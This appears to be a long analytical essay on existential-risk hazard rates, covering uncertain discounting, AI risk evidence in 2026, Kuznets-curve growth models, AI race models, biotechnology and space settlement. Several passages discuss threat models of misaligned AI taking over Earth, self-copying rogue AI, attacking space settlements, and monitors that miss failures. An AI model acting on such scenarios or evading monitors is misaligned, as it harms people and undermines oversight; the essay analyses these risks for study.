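This effect comes from work on how to value the future under uncertainty. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), Peter Sozou asked why animals and people discount a delayed reward steeply at first and then more gently. He considered a constant but unknown risk that the reward will disappear before it arrives. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives to time t is 1/(1 + kt), and the estimated hazard rate is k/(1 + kt), which keeps falling. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about interest rates the same year in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. When the right rate is uncertain, the high possible rates shrink the value of the distant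 future so much that they soon add almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. In the table above, that is 0.01 percent.

If the rate is constant but unknown, the estimate of it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates people still consider possible. The speed of the fall therefore measures their uncertainty, and the fall stops once they are sure of the rate.

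The expert panel's falling rates for rapid AI progress could have the same cause. Someone who thought there was a 13 percent chance that AI carries a constant risk of 2 percent a year, and an 87 percent chance that it carries none, would forecast a total risk of about 1.1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Those figures almost exactly match the panel's medians, even though this person would not expect anyone to make AI safer. So we can't tell from the medians whether the experts expect the danger to shrink or are unsure how large it is.

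For AI, survival so far should have only a small effect on the estimate. With the two rates in the example, four uneventful years lower it only from 0.505 to 0.495 percent. Someone whose estimate has halved since 2022 needs a better reason than survival. Only people who expected disaster within a few years have learned much from surviving this long.

### What would count as a real fall

A real fall needs a cause other than the passage of time. The clearest cause would be removing a source of risk. If inspectors could confirm that nobody was training more dangerous systems, the transition risk would drop at once, and people could know this without waiting 3,000 years. Similarly, astronomers who had found every large asteroid and could deflect them would not need a long record without impacts to know that the risk had fallen.

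Where the source of risk remains, near misses are the best guide, if someone counts them consistently. The total matters because if serious failures per task halved while people gave AI four times as many tasks, there would be twice as many failures. Reports can also drop because monitors miss more, which testers can check by planting failures. If monitors caught 80 percent of the planted failures and reported 40 real ones, the true number was probably about 50. If a year later they caught 40 percent and reported 30, the true number had probably risen to about 75.

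Safeguards should also work on systems more capable than those their designers had in mind. A method's repeated success on models of the same ability shows that the state risk is under control, but it is weak evidence about the next transition. Stronger evidence would be developers correctly predicting, over several generations of models, how each new one would fail. Outsiders would need to run these tests, because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in good results.

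Repeated forecasts would help if they all covered the same length of time. The chance of catastrophe "by 2100" shrinks every year because less time is left, even if the annual risk stays the same. At a constant annual risk of 0.1 percent, it is 7.1 percent in 2026 and 4.9 percent in 2050. To avoid this, a panel could estimate each year the risk over the next five years, and its members could state which changes in the world had changed their estimates.

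All this evidence concerns a fall that has already happened, so it isn't enough for the falling-risk standard.

### The direction of AI risk in 2026

Little evidence from 2026 suggests that the risk from AI is falling. AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee in several respects, which makes near misses more dangerous and harder to count.

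The pace of progress supports the same conclusion. The expert panel's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for the century, and about twelve times as high for the period before 2030. In written comments, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. AI has so far improved faster than most tournament forecasters expected. The annual rate can also rise while the total risk stays the same, if that risk is spread over fewer years. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If all of the risk came before that year, the average annual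 rate would have risen by more than half between the two surveys.

Researchers' views on policy seem to have shifted too. Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues found that about 35 percent of the researchers they surveyed wanted slower progress. This is only mild evidence, because the questions and samples differ and researchers can want slower development without estimating a higher risk.

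Some evidence is more hopeful. In June 2026 the US government ordered that no foreign national should have access to two of Anthropic's newest models. This shows that a government can act quickly when it is worried, though the order came after the models' release. The expert panel gave even odds that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model on safety grounds before its release. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI was 9 percent, down from 14 percent a year earlier. But the same researchers' answers to the direct question about extinction had not fallen, so the drop may be due more to the question's wording than to a change in the danger.

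The current rate could still be low, as the International AI Safety Report's judgment of existing systems suggests, because the worry is mainly about their successors. If so, the annual risk in 2026 is at an early stage of its rise.

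## Economic models in which risk rises and then falls

The hazard rate from AI may still be rising, but some economists expect existential risk to rise and then fall as societies grow richer. They reason that people accept danger in exchange for growth when they are poor, and can afford to pay for safety once they are richer. If they are right, the world could eventually meet the falling-risk standard even if nobody plans for the distant future.

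### From pollution to existential risk

The idea comes from research on pollution. When a poor country industrialises, its air gets dirtier because people want higher incomes more than they want clean air. Once they are richer, they pay for filters and cleaner power stations, and the air improves. A graph of pollution against income is then an upside-down U, which economists call the environmental Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality. City smog fits the curve better than carbon dioxide. Global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising as incomes grew, partly because each country suffers only a small share of the harm it causes. Existential risk has the same problem, since a country that pays to reduce it gets only a small share of the benefit.

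Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied the idea to existential risk in a September 2019 draft and a 2020 working paper. He suggested that people may be living through a unique "time of perils", when they are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

The economy in this first model has two sectors. One produces consumption goods, C, and the other produces safety goods, H, which means anything that lowers existential risk. The hazard rate is

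h = k × C^a / H^b

where k, a and b are constants. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, for example, doubling both sectors raises the hazard rate by 7 percent. To keep the rate steady while consumption doubles, people have to produce 2.5 times as many safety goods. They can do this by moving workers and researchers from consumption to safety, and in the model they do so as they grow richer. With moderate values for the constants, the hazard rate rises and then falls. If consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety goods lower it, no such shift is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

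The result depends heavily on that one equation, which reduces everything that affects existential risk to two totals. Other plausible equations lead to different conclusions, so the model is better evidence that a Kuznets curve could occur than that one will.

### A planner who trades consumption for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a different model in December 2024 and revised the paper in December 2025 and January 2026. In the December 2025 abstract, they keep the Kuznets curve as one of two indirect ways growth can lower risk. The other is that growth brings technological solutions sooner. The equations and parameters below come from the December 2024 version.

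The level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume if they ignored existential risk. A planner, an imaginary government for the whole world, chooses the share x that they actually consume:

C = A × x

The remainder pays for safety. Some of it is direct spending, such as monitoring for new diseases, and some is income that people give up by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The hazard rate is

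h = k × A^α × x^β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is positive, so new technology raises the hazard rate unless policy changes. They also assume β is greater than α, which means people can always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Without this assumption, they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts it by three quarters.

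The planner wants to maximise people's expected wellbeing, or utility:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Gamma (γ) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to people who consume four times as much. The scale is set so that life is just worth living when C is 1. The planner has no special concern for humanity's distant future and discounts future wellbeing by 2 percent a year, so wellbeing a century from now counts only about 14 percent as much as wellbeing today.

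Suppose the planner considers giving up 1 percent of this year's consumption. The cost in utility is 1 percent of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard rate falls by β percent, and each reduction is worth more the more valuable the future is. If V is the expected value of the future after discounting, safety is worth buying once

β × h × V > C^(1−γ)

In the paper's example, today's consumption is about 9, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, and V is about 70. The left side is then 0.15 and the right side 0.33. The planner would lose more than twice as much from giving up consumption as it would gain from the added safety, so people consume everything they can, and the hazard rate rises by 2 percent a year along with technology.

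Twenty-five years later, people are richer and value extra consumption less, so the right side has fallen to 0.26. The left side has risen to 0.26 because both the hazard rate and the value of the future have gone up. From then on, the planner buys safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "a luxury". They chose the starting point so that a year of life today is worth about four times a year's consumption, in line with economists' estimates. If consumption quadrupled, a year of life would be worth about ten times a year's consumption.

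### Why gamma has to exceed 1

Once the planner has begun to buy safety, the best policy keeps the two sides equal, which gives a formula for the hazard rate:

h = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows. The denominator can't shrink to match, because V rises towards a fixed ceiling. With γ at 1.5, for example, utility can never exceed 2 a year and V can never exceed 100, and in the long run a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard rate. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, which is easily fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

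If γ is 1, the numerator is always 1. V grows roughly in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. If γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and V eventually grows as fast as the numerator. People still spend a growing share on safety, but only enough to offset the growing danger from new technology, so the hazard rate levels off above zero.

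This table keeps the paper's other parameters and changes only γ:

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | levels off at 0.5 percent a year | zero |
| 1 | approaches 1/t a year | zero |
| 1.1 | halves every 730 years | above zero |
| 1.5 | halves every 170 years | about 65 percent from today |
| 2 | halves every 104 years | above zero |
| 3 | halves every 69 years | above zero |

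Charles Jones had found almost the same threshold in the 2016 Russian roulette model, except that a γ of exactly 1 is also enough in that model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate, and estimates of up to 2 are standard in macroeconomics. Economists infer these figures from how people work, save and invest. Nobody has observed how a society many times richer than ours would weigh consumption against extinction, and whether it could survive depends on whether the figure is 1 or 1.5. New technology might also give people better things to buy, such as much longer lives, in which case extra consumption would lose its value more slowly than in the past.

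Growth also has to continue. With these parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady exponential growth is fast enough, but growth that keeps slowing might not be.

### Most of the risk comes after the peak

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts the present 75 years later. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year to match the Stern Review. In the simulation, the rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity today has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever.

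These figures are enough to work out how much of the danger comes before the peak. The hazard rate grows by 2 percent a year for 25 years, so the cumulative risk over that time is

0.001 × ∫₀²⁵ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.5 − 1) ≈ 0.032

A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of −ln 0.65, or 0.431, over the whole future. About 92 percent of this risk comes after the peak. Humanity has about a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe before the peak and, if it survives that long, about a one in three chance of a catastrophe afterward.

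Solving the model's equations for later dates shows how slowly the danger fades:

| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Share of possible consumption given up for safety | Consumption compared with today | Total risk still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 percent | none | 1 | 35 percent |
| 25 (peak) | 0.18 percent | none | 1.6 times | 32 percent |
| 75 | 0.14 percent | 46 percent | 2.4 times | 27 percent |
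| 125 | 0.11 percent | 71 percent | 3.5 times | 22 percent |
| 225 | 0.07 percent | 92 percent | 7.6 times | 15 percent |
| 325 | 0.04 percent | 97 percent | 17 times | 10 percent |

The hazard rate takes a century after its peak to return to its present level. Nearly all of the risk still lies ahead when the rate begins to fall, so the start of the decline does not mean the danger is over.

Even the falling-risk standard would be too easy to meet in this world. If "low" means 1 in 950 a year, the limit for a 10 percent risk over a century, the hazard rate drops below it for good about 135 years from now and is on course to keep falling towards zero. Humanity still faces a 22 percent risk at that point, because the rate is falling by less than half a percent a year and a lot of risk builds up before it becomes negligible.

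The sacrifices in the table are also very large. People keep getting richer, but within 125 years they give up almost three quarters of what they could consume. A society willing to spend only a tenth of its income on safety would not follow this path.

The shape of the curve matters more than the exact numbers, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make their graph clear. In their basic model, the hazard rate rises only while people spend nothing on safety, but over the past century both the hazard rate and safety spending seem to have risen. In a second version, the first small amounts of safety spending are extremely effective, so the planner spends on safety from the beginning, and the hazard rate still rises before it falls. A third version treats safety as a series of independent safeguards, each with the same chance of failing. The hazard rate then eventually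 falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent, and people would face much less risk after the peak.

### Whether money can buy safety from new technology

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis but doesn't find it convincing. He criticises the 2020 model in *High risk, low reward*. According to a forum *Summary* of that paper, the problem is that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of existential risk, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from advances in technology. People could consume very little and still die from an engineered virus, so a growing willingness to give up consumption might not protect them.

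Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising the earlier model and that they believe the new one is robust to this criticism. The new model does answer the objection as stated, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly and giving up consumption can mean banning a dangerous technology. The Kuznets curve also appears in their model of transition risk, but survival then requires the stricter condition that β exceed α + ζ, where ζ is again the effect of the speed of progress on the hazard rate.

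The new model still assumes that, however dangerous technology becomes, the planner can bring the hazard rate as close to zero as desired by giving up enough consumption. This is plausible for pandemics, where more money buys more monitoring and faster vaccines. It is less clear for AI. People can give up income by not building dangerous systems, which would lower the risk. But if they do build a superintelligence, nobody knows whether any amount of spending would be enough to keep it under control.

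Safety technology can be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and researchers who study dangerous viruses to design vaccines might let one escape. If some of this added danger can't be removed, the hazard rate will level off above zero, and catastrophe will be certain to happen eventually. A planner could avoid the problem by relying on bans and treaties, which don't require new technology, but these may be harder to maintain than a vaccine programme.

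In a more general version of the model, safety can also become so expensive that consumption stops growing. People's willingness to pay for safety then stops rising, and under fairly mild conditions the hazard rate doesn't fall to zero.

AI may also develop too quickly for this mechanism to help. In the AI Futures Project's example, the dangerous period lasts only eighteen months. At 2 percent growth a year, people would be only 3 percent richer by the end, which would hardly change how much they were willing to spend on safety. AI might make growth much faster, and the prospect of great wealth could make people more careful in advance because they would have more to lose, but this effect is small in the simulation. Even if the planner expected unlimited wealth tomorrow, V could rise only from about 70 to 100, and it still wouldn't be worth giving up any consumption today to reduce a hazard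 rate of 0.1 percent a year.

The planner would act at once if the present danger were greater. With today's consumption and V at 70, safety is worth buying when the hazard rate is above about 0.24 percent a year. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month would justify an immediate and very large sacrifice, whether or not people were about to become richer. Real governments, however, might not behave as the planner does.

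### Whether anyone acts like the planner

Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 on work aimed specifically at reducing existential risk, which is roughly 0.00014 percent of annual world consumption of about $72.5 trillion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and many measures against smaller disasters that also reduce existential risk.

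Low spending today is not necessarily a mistake, since in the simulation the best policy is to spend nothing for another 25 years. But this result depends on how much spending reduces risk. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the probability of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Spending about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption would therefore cut the risk by at least 5 percent, which implies that β is at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation.

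If β were 87 and the rest of the simulation stayed the same, the planner would already be giving up 3 or 4 percent of consumption and would have cut the hazard rate by about 95 percent. Real governments spend far less. Either safety is far more expensive than Shulman and Thornley think, or governments don't act like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the calculation doesn't show that β stays constant, so the returns could fall sharply after the first few hundred billion dollars. Even so, the gap in spending is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption of optimal policy. If governments don't buy safety while it is cheap, they may not buy it once it becomes expensive, even if they are richer by then.

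Popular accounts of the paper tend to treat the Kuznets curve as a reason to speed up. 2PM concludes that "growth builds its own seatbelts", but adds that policymakers have to respond rationally. *AI acceleration*, a January 2025 article in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. The Australian economist and MP Andrew Leigh also discussed the subject in a 2026 lecture. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

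### Jones and the case for stopping

Jones's models give a different answer to the same question. They use the same kind of utility function, but the danger comes only from developing new technology, and the planner can't reduce it by spending on safety. The only way to avoid further risk is to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, when γ is above 1, the planner in the Russian roulette model lets technology grow to the level

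Â = ((π + γ − 1) / π)^(1/(γ−1))

and then ends growth for good. Here π is the cumulative risk that people take on each time technology grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If π is 0.1, every doubling of technology carries a total risk of about 6.7 percent.

The second column of this table shows where the planner would stop in that case, if a year of life today is worth four times a year's consumption. The third column uses the same utility function to show the largest risk of killing everyone that would be worth taking in a single gamble for unlimited consumption for ever, if the alternative was to stay safely at today's level.

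| γ | Technology level at which growth stops | Largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 2.2 times today's | 20 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 times today's | 11 percent |

A high γ makes people more cautious in Jones's models and makes survival more likely in the Kuznets models, in both cases because the benefit of further consumption falls faster as people get richer. The planner responds by spending more on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and by giving up growth in Jones's.

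In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones applies this reasoning to AI. According to Faster, please!'s summary, people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic benefits alone, and even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Jones makes an exception if AI could help people live longer, because extra years of life offset the risk of death more directly than extra consumption does.

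Stopping is attractive in these models partly because it immediately cuts the hazard rate to zero, which meets both standards. In reality, nuclear weapons and existing AI systems could remain dangerous. The result also depends on the assumption that each new technology is equally risky however fast it is developed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that very slow growth is better than none if faster development makes each technology riskier.

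### When competitors replace the planner

Each of these models has a single planner who weighs all the harm a catastrophe would cause, but several companies and governments are developing AI, and each has to consider what its rivals will do. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised this objection to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, arguing that people might spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear could remain no matter how rich they become.

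Models of AI races give reasons to take the objection seriously. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

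In their model, firms in markets above a critical size also keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A single planner would never do this, but a firm may find it worse to let a rival get there first. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This weakens the link between wealth and safety on which the Kuznets curve depends. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve outcomes in some circumstances.

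In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors always deploy AGI earlier than a planner acting for society would. The loss from competition is greatest when a catastrophe would do the most damage, and it shrinks as safety research nears completion.

But competition doesn't always eliminate caution. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is high enough, it is in each firm's own interest to slow to the pace of safety research, even without government intervention. When the risk is low, they race, and when it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

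The level of risk that counts as low for a firm can be very high for humanity. In the model, two equally advanced firms both earn more by racing for ever than by keeping pace with safety if

hazard rate < growth rate of profits when racing − growth rate of profits when keeping pace

If profits would grow by 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent at the safe pace, the firms prefer to race at any hazard rate below 5 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, humanity would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving 50 years. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation would start spending on safety today at a hazard rate about a twentieth as high. The firms tolerate more risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

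In this model, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is great enough, firms that are not too far ahead of safety research can wait for it to catch up and then keep pace with it, which brings the hazard rate down to zero. If the danger is smaller, they may race forever, in which case the leading systems keep moving further ahead of safety research and the hazard rate never falls. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely but can't guarantee it. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its most capable systems can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

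*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft paper, comes closest to combining a race with the Kuznets curve. In one model, competitors who get richer by racing stop once they are rich enough, so wealth can still make people safer without a single planner, though the outcome is often worse than the one a planner would choose. In a second model, trust between the teams helps. A large lead also helps, because the leading team can then spend as much on safety as society would want and still win.

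## What could keep the rate low after advanced AI

In a 2022 comment, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He gives seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive a nuclear winter, and local production would let economies regrow after a disruption. Space settlements would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years.

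Shulman guesses that the remaining risk would be about one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as someone shutting down a simulation we live in. That is 1 in 100 million a year, the rate Russell thought people would accept. At that rate, the total risk would reach 10 percent after about 10.5 million years.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful. *High risk, low reward* points out that the same reasoning therefore suggests that risk will rise unless people learn to manage it.

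Most of the developments on the list also can't substitute for one another, because risks from different sources add up. Even if the others eliminated every other risk, a 0.1 percent annual risk from engineered diseases would leave humanity with only a 37 percent chance of surviving another thousand years.

### Wealth and recovery

Protection from natural disasters would lower the total risk very little. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and existential risk from all sources at 1 in 6. Eliminating every natural danger would therefore reduce the total from about 16.67 percent to 16.66 percent. Wealth matters more for motivating people to spend on safety than for protecting them from natural disasters.

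Local production and technology for surviving a nuclear winter would help enough people live through a war or economic collapse to rebuild, though they would not make either rarer. They could greatly reduce existential risk from nuclear war, which, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes, probably wouldn't kill everybody anyway. They would help much less against a hostile AI, which could keep looking for survivors.

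### Biotechnology in many hands

Engineered diseases are harder to guard against because many people may become able to make them. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this with two numbers. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization lasts y years is

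C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the hazard rate is about E × P a year, and the median lifetime of a civilization is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high E could go for biotechnology, he searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, about 180,000 of them on at least five articles. The formula gives these median lifetimes:

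| Number of actors (E) | Each has a 1 in 1 million chance a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350,000 years | 3.5 million years | 350 million years |
| 10,000 | 69 years | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 8 months | 7 years | 690 years |

For a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each actor's yearly chance can be about 1 in 2,900 if there are two actors, but only about 1 in 1.4 billion if there are a million. Sotos thinks human nature may make such a low figure impossible.

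If the number of actors keeps growing by 1 percent a year, civilization's median lifetime drops from 600 years to about 195. The hazard rate rises every year, so a world that met the safe-state standard at first would later stop meeting it. To meet the falling-risk standard, people have to reduce the danger from each actor faster than the number of actors grows. If E × P starts at 0.1 percent a year, the number of actors grows by 1 percent a year, and the chance per actor falls by 2 percent a year, cumulative risk over all time is about 0.1, which leaves about a 90 percent chance of survival.

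The lifetimes in the table are not forecasts, because the authors Sotos counted are only people who might be able to use a future weapon, and nobody has measured P. His model also treats a civilization as ended when it can no longer communicate between the stars, though humanity might recover from that. It leaves out the possibility that a near miss would make people more careful. But regardless of these details, a thousand times as many independent actors means a thousand times the risk, unless each becomes less dangerous.

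Better defences would reduce E, because an attack that people can stop no longer ends civilization. Sotos gives several reasons why defences might lag behind. Each new attack may need its own remedy, and influenza A alone has about 880 million variants that differ in just two letters of genetic code. People would also have to detect an attack, develop a treatment, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease spread too far. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI report, Barnett and Scher (2025) are similarly pessimistic because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

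The best reply is that Shulman's barriers and sterilization work without anyone having to identify the disease. A good air filter stops a new virus as well as an old one. This avoids most of the delay that worries Sotos, but only if people install the equipment almost everywhere before an attack and maintain it through long periods without one.

### Space settlement

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption in quick succession. But the people who worry most about existential risk mainly fear engineered diseases and misaligned AI. He finds it hard to believe that an AI able to take over the Earth would fail to overcome a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for an attack, but humanity won't have such distant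 settlements for millennia.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that only a few settlements would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, and some might cut off all communication to protect themselves. Ord thinks misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Rendall answers that an AI transmitted as a signal needs someone to receive it. He thinks that if there were ten settlements in the solar system, there is a reasonable chance that at least some would isolate themselves.

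A commenter on Rendall's post objects that the AI could send a spacecraft to attack settlements in space. A present-day probe can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement that needs machines to supply its air would be easier to destroy than a city on Earth. Rendall replies that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but an AI that wanted all the available matter and energy would have a reason to take theirs. Settlements in the solar system would therefore protect people much better from a pandemic on Earth than from a hostile superintelligence.

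Spreading to other stars could create new risks. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum essay from 2025, describes disasters that could destroy a civilization of any size. They include self-replicating machines that hunt for life, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Any settlement could start such a disaster for all the others. Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilization because he doesn't expect one attack to kill them all. If one attack could, every settlement would add to E. With 100 million independent star systems, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance a year of starting such a disaster, the hazard rate would be 1 in 10,000 a year, and civilization's half-life would be 6,900 years.

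Continued expansion makes the falling-risk standard very hard to meet. If people spread in all directions at a constant speed, the number of settled systems grows with the cube of time. Cumulative risk then stays finite only if the yearly risk per system falls faster than 1/t⁴.

This argument depends on whether such disasters are possible and whether anyone could defend against them. The essay gives vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being possible. Its author expects attackers to have the advantage at the limits of technology, but admits that this is a minority view. Rendall points out that most international relations scholars who use the idea of a balance between attack and defence think it tends to favour defence, and great distances would probably help the defender. But there would be no defence against vacuum decay, so people could only prevent it.

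The essay therefore recommends setting up a system of government before the first interstellar mission, for which it cites a median forecast of 2248. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in *Dark Skies*, arguing that people should not settle space for several centuries, if ever. Lankhof, in *Security Among The Stars*, thinks settlement can significantly increase security at a manageable cost if people do it right. Whoever is correct, settlement is too slow to end an emergency caused by AI in this century.

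### Wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power was growing faster than its wisdom. Ord describes humanity as a young collective agent that could acquire *civilizational virtues* such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have virtues that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why wisdom should increase dramatically or how it would reduce the risk so much. His main example is uniting the world. He considers countries with at least 5 percent of the world's population. Only China and India exceed that share, though the United States comes close. If such a country's government cares about a catastrophe in proportion to the number of its own people at risk, unity would make the problem at most twenty times as important to it. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from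 20 percent a century to 1 percent, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries.

Thorstad's limit seems too strict, because unity could also remove the causes of some dangers. Countries that rush to build weapons or powerful AI because they fear one another would have less reason to do so if they were no longer rivals. Risk could then fall by much more than concern rises.

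Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and government commissioners who represent future generations help make governments more patient, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. But a very patient government may not be necessary. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model discounts the future heavily and still drives the risk towards zero.

A more serious problem is that wisdom can be lost. Leaders who lived through the Cuban missile crisis became more careful, but they could not guarantee that their successors would be. Wisdom can start to lower the risk, but it can keep the risk falling for thousands of years only if each generation teaches it to the next or builds it into lasting institutions.

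### A ceiling on technology

If technology reaches a ceiling, as Ord suggests it might, dangerous transitions will end. But humanity would first have to survive the remaining ones. If 50 dangerous technologies remained and each carried a 1 percent risk, the total risk before the ceiling would be about 40 percent.

Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, sees little sign that the problem will end. He argues that deeper understanding of the world keeps giving people more power to damage it, and that AI is only the latest example. The essay on interstellar travel offers weak evidence for a ceiling. It lists 100 dangers from space by decade of discovery, and the rate of discovery seems to have peaked. But natural dangers from space are not representative of future weapons, and the essay's author expects that discoveries could speed up again if AI became much more intelligent.

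A ceiling would also leave the state risk in place. The hazard rate could be very low if the most advanced technology favoured defence, but it would stay high if that technology included a cheap weapon that nothing could stop. Sotos warns that defence against some biological attacks might be impossible in principle, since every known living thing has to respond to its environment and an attacker could exploit that response. A ceiling therefore supports the safe-state standard only if defence is strong when people reach it. To meet the falling-risk standard, people would also have to keep improving their institutions after the technology had stopped changing.

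### Aligned AI as a guard

Thorstad's criticisms don't cover the most important item on Shulman's list. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says a reply would depend on questions too difficult for a single paper. His separate paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that there is too little support for the growth assumptions behind predictions that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This is an objection to how fast AI would improve. AI that improved gradually could still protect people, although its owners would spend longer facing rivals with similar systems.

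Shulman argues that a misaligned AI that copied itself today could expand into a solar system full of unused energy and materials, enough for trillions of AI systems for every person alive. Once aligned AI had taken up that space, a new rogue system would have little room to grow and would face enormous numbers of AI police. Governments could jointly build and inspect these systems and use them to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

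The guards would have to be extremely reliable. If someone made one serious attempt a year to cause a catastrophe and the guards stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, the hazard rate would be 0.1 percent a year. To reach Shulman's one in a million per century, they could let through only 1 attempt in 100 million. They might reach that level of risk more easily by preventing attempts than by defeating them, since an attacker without materials or computing power can't make a serious attempt.

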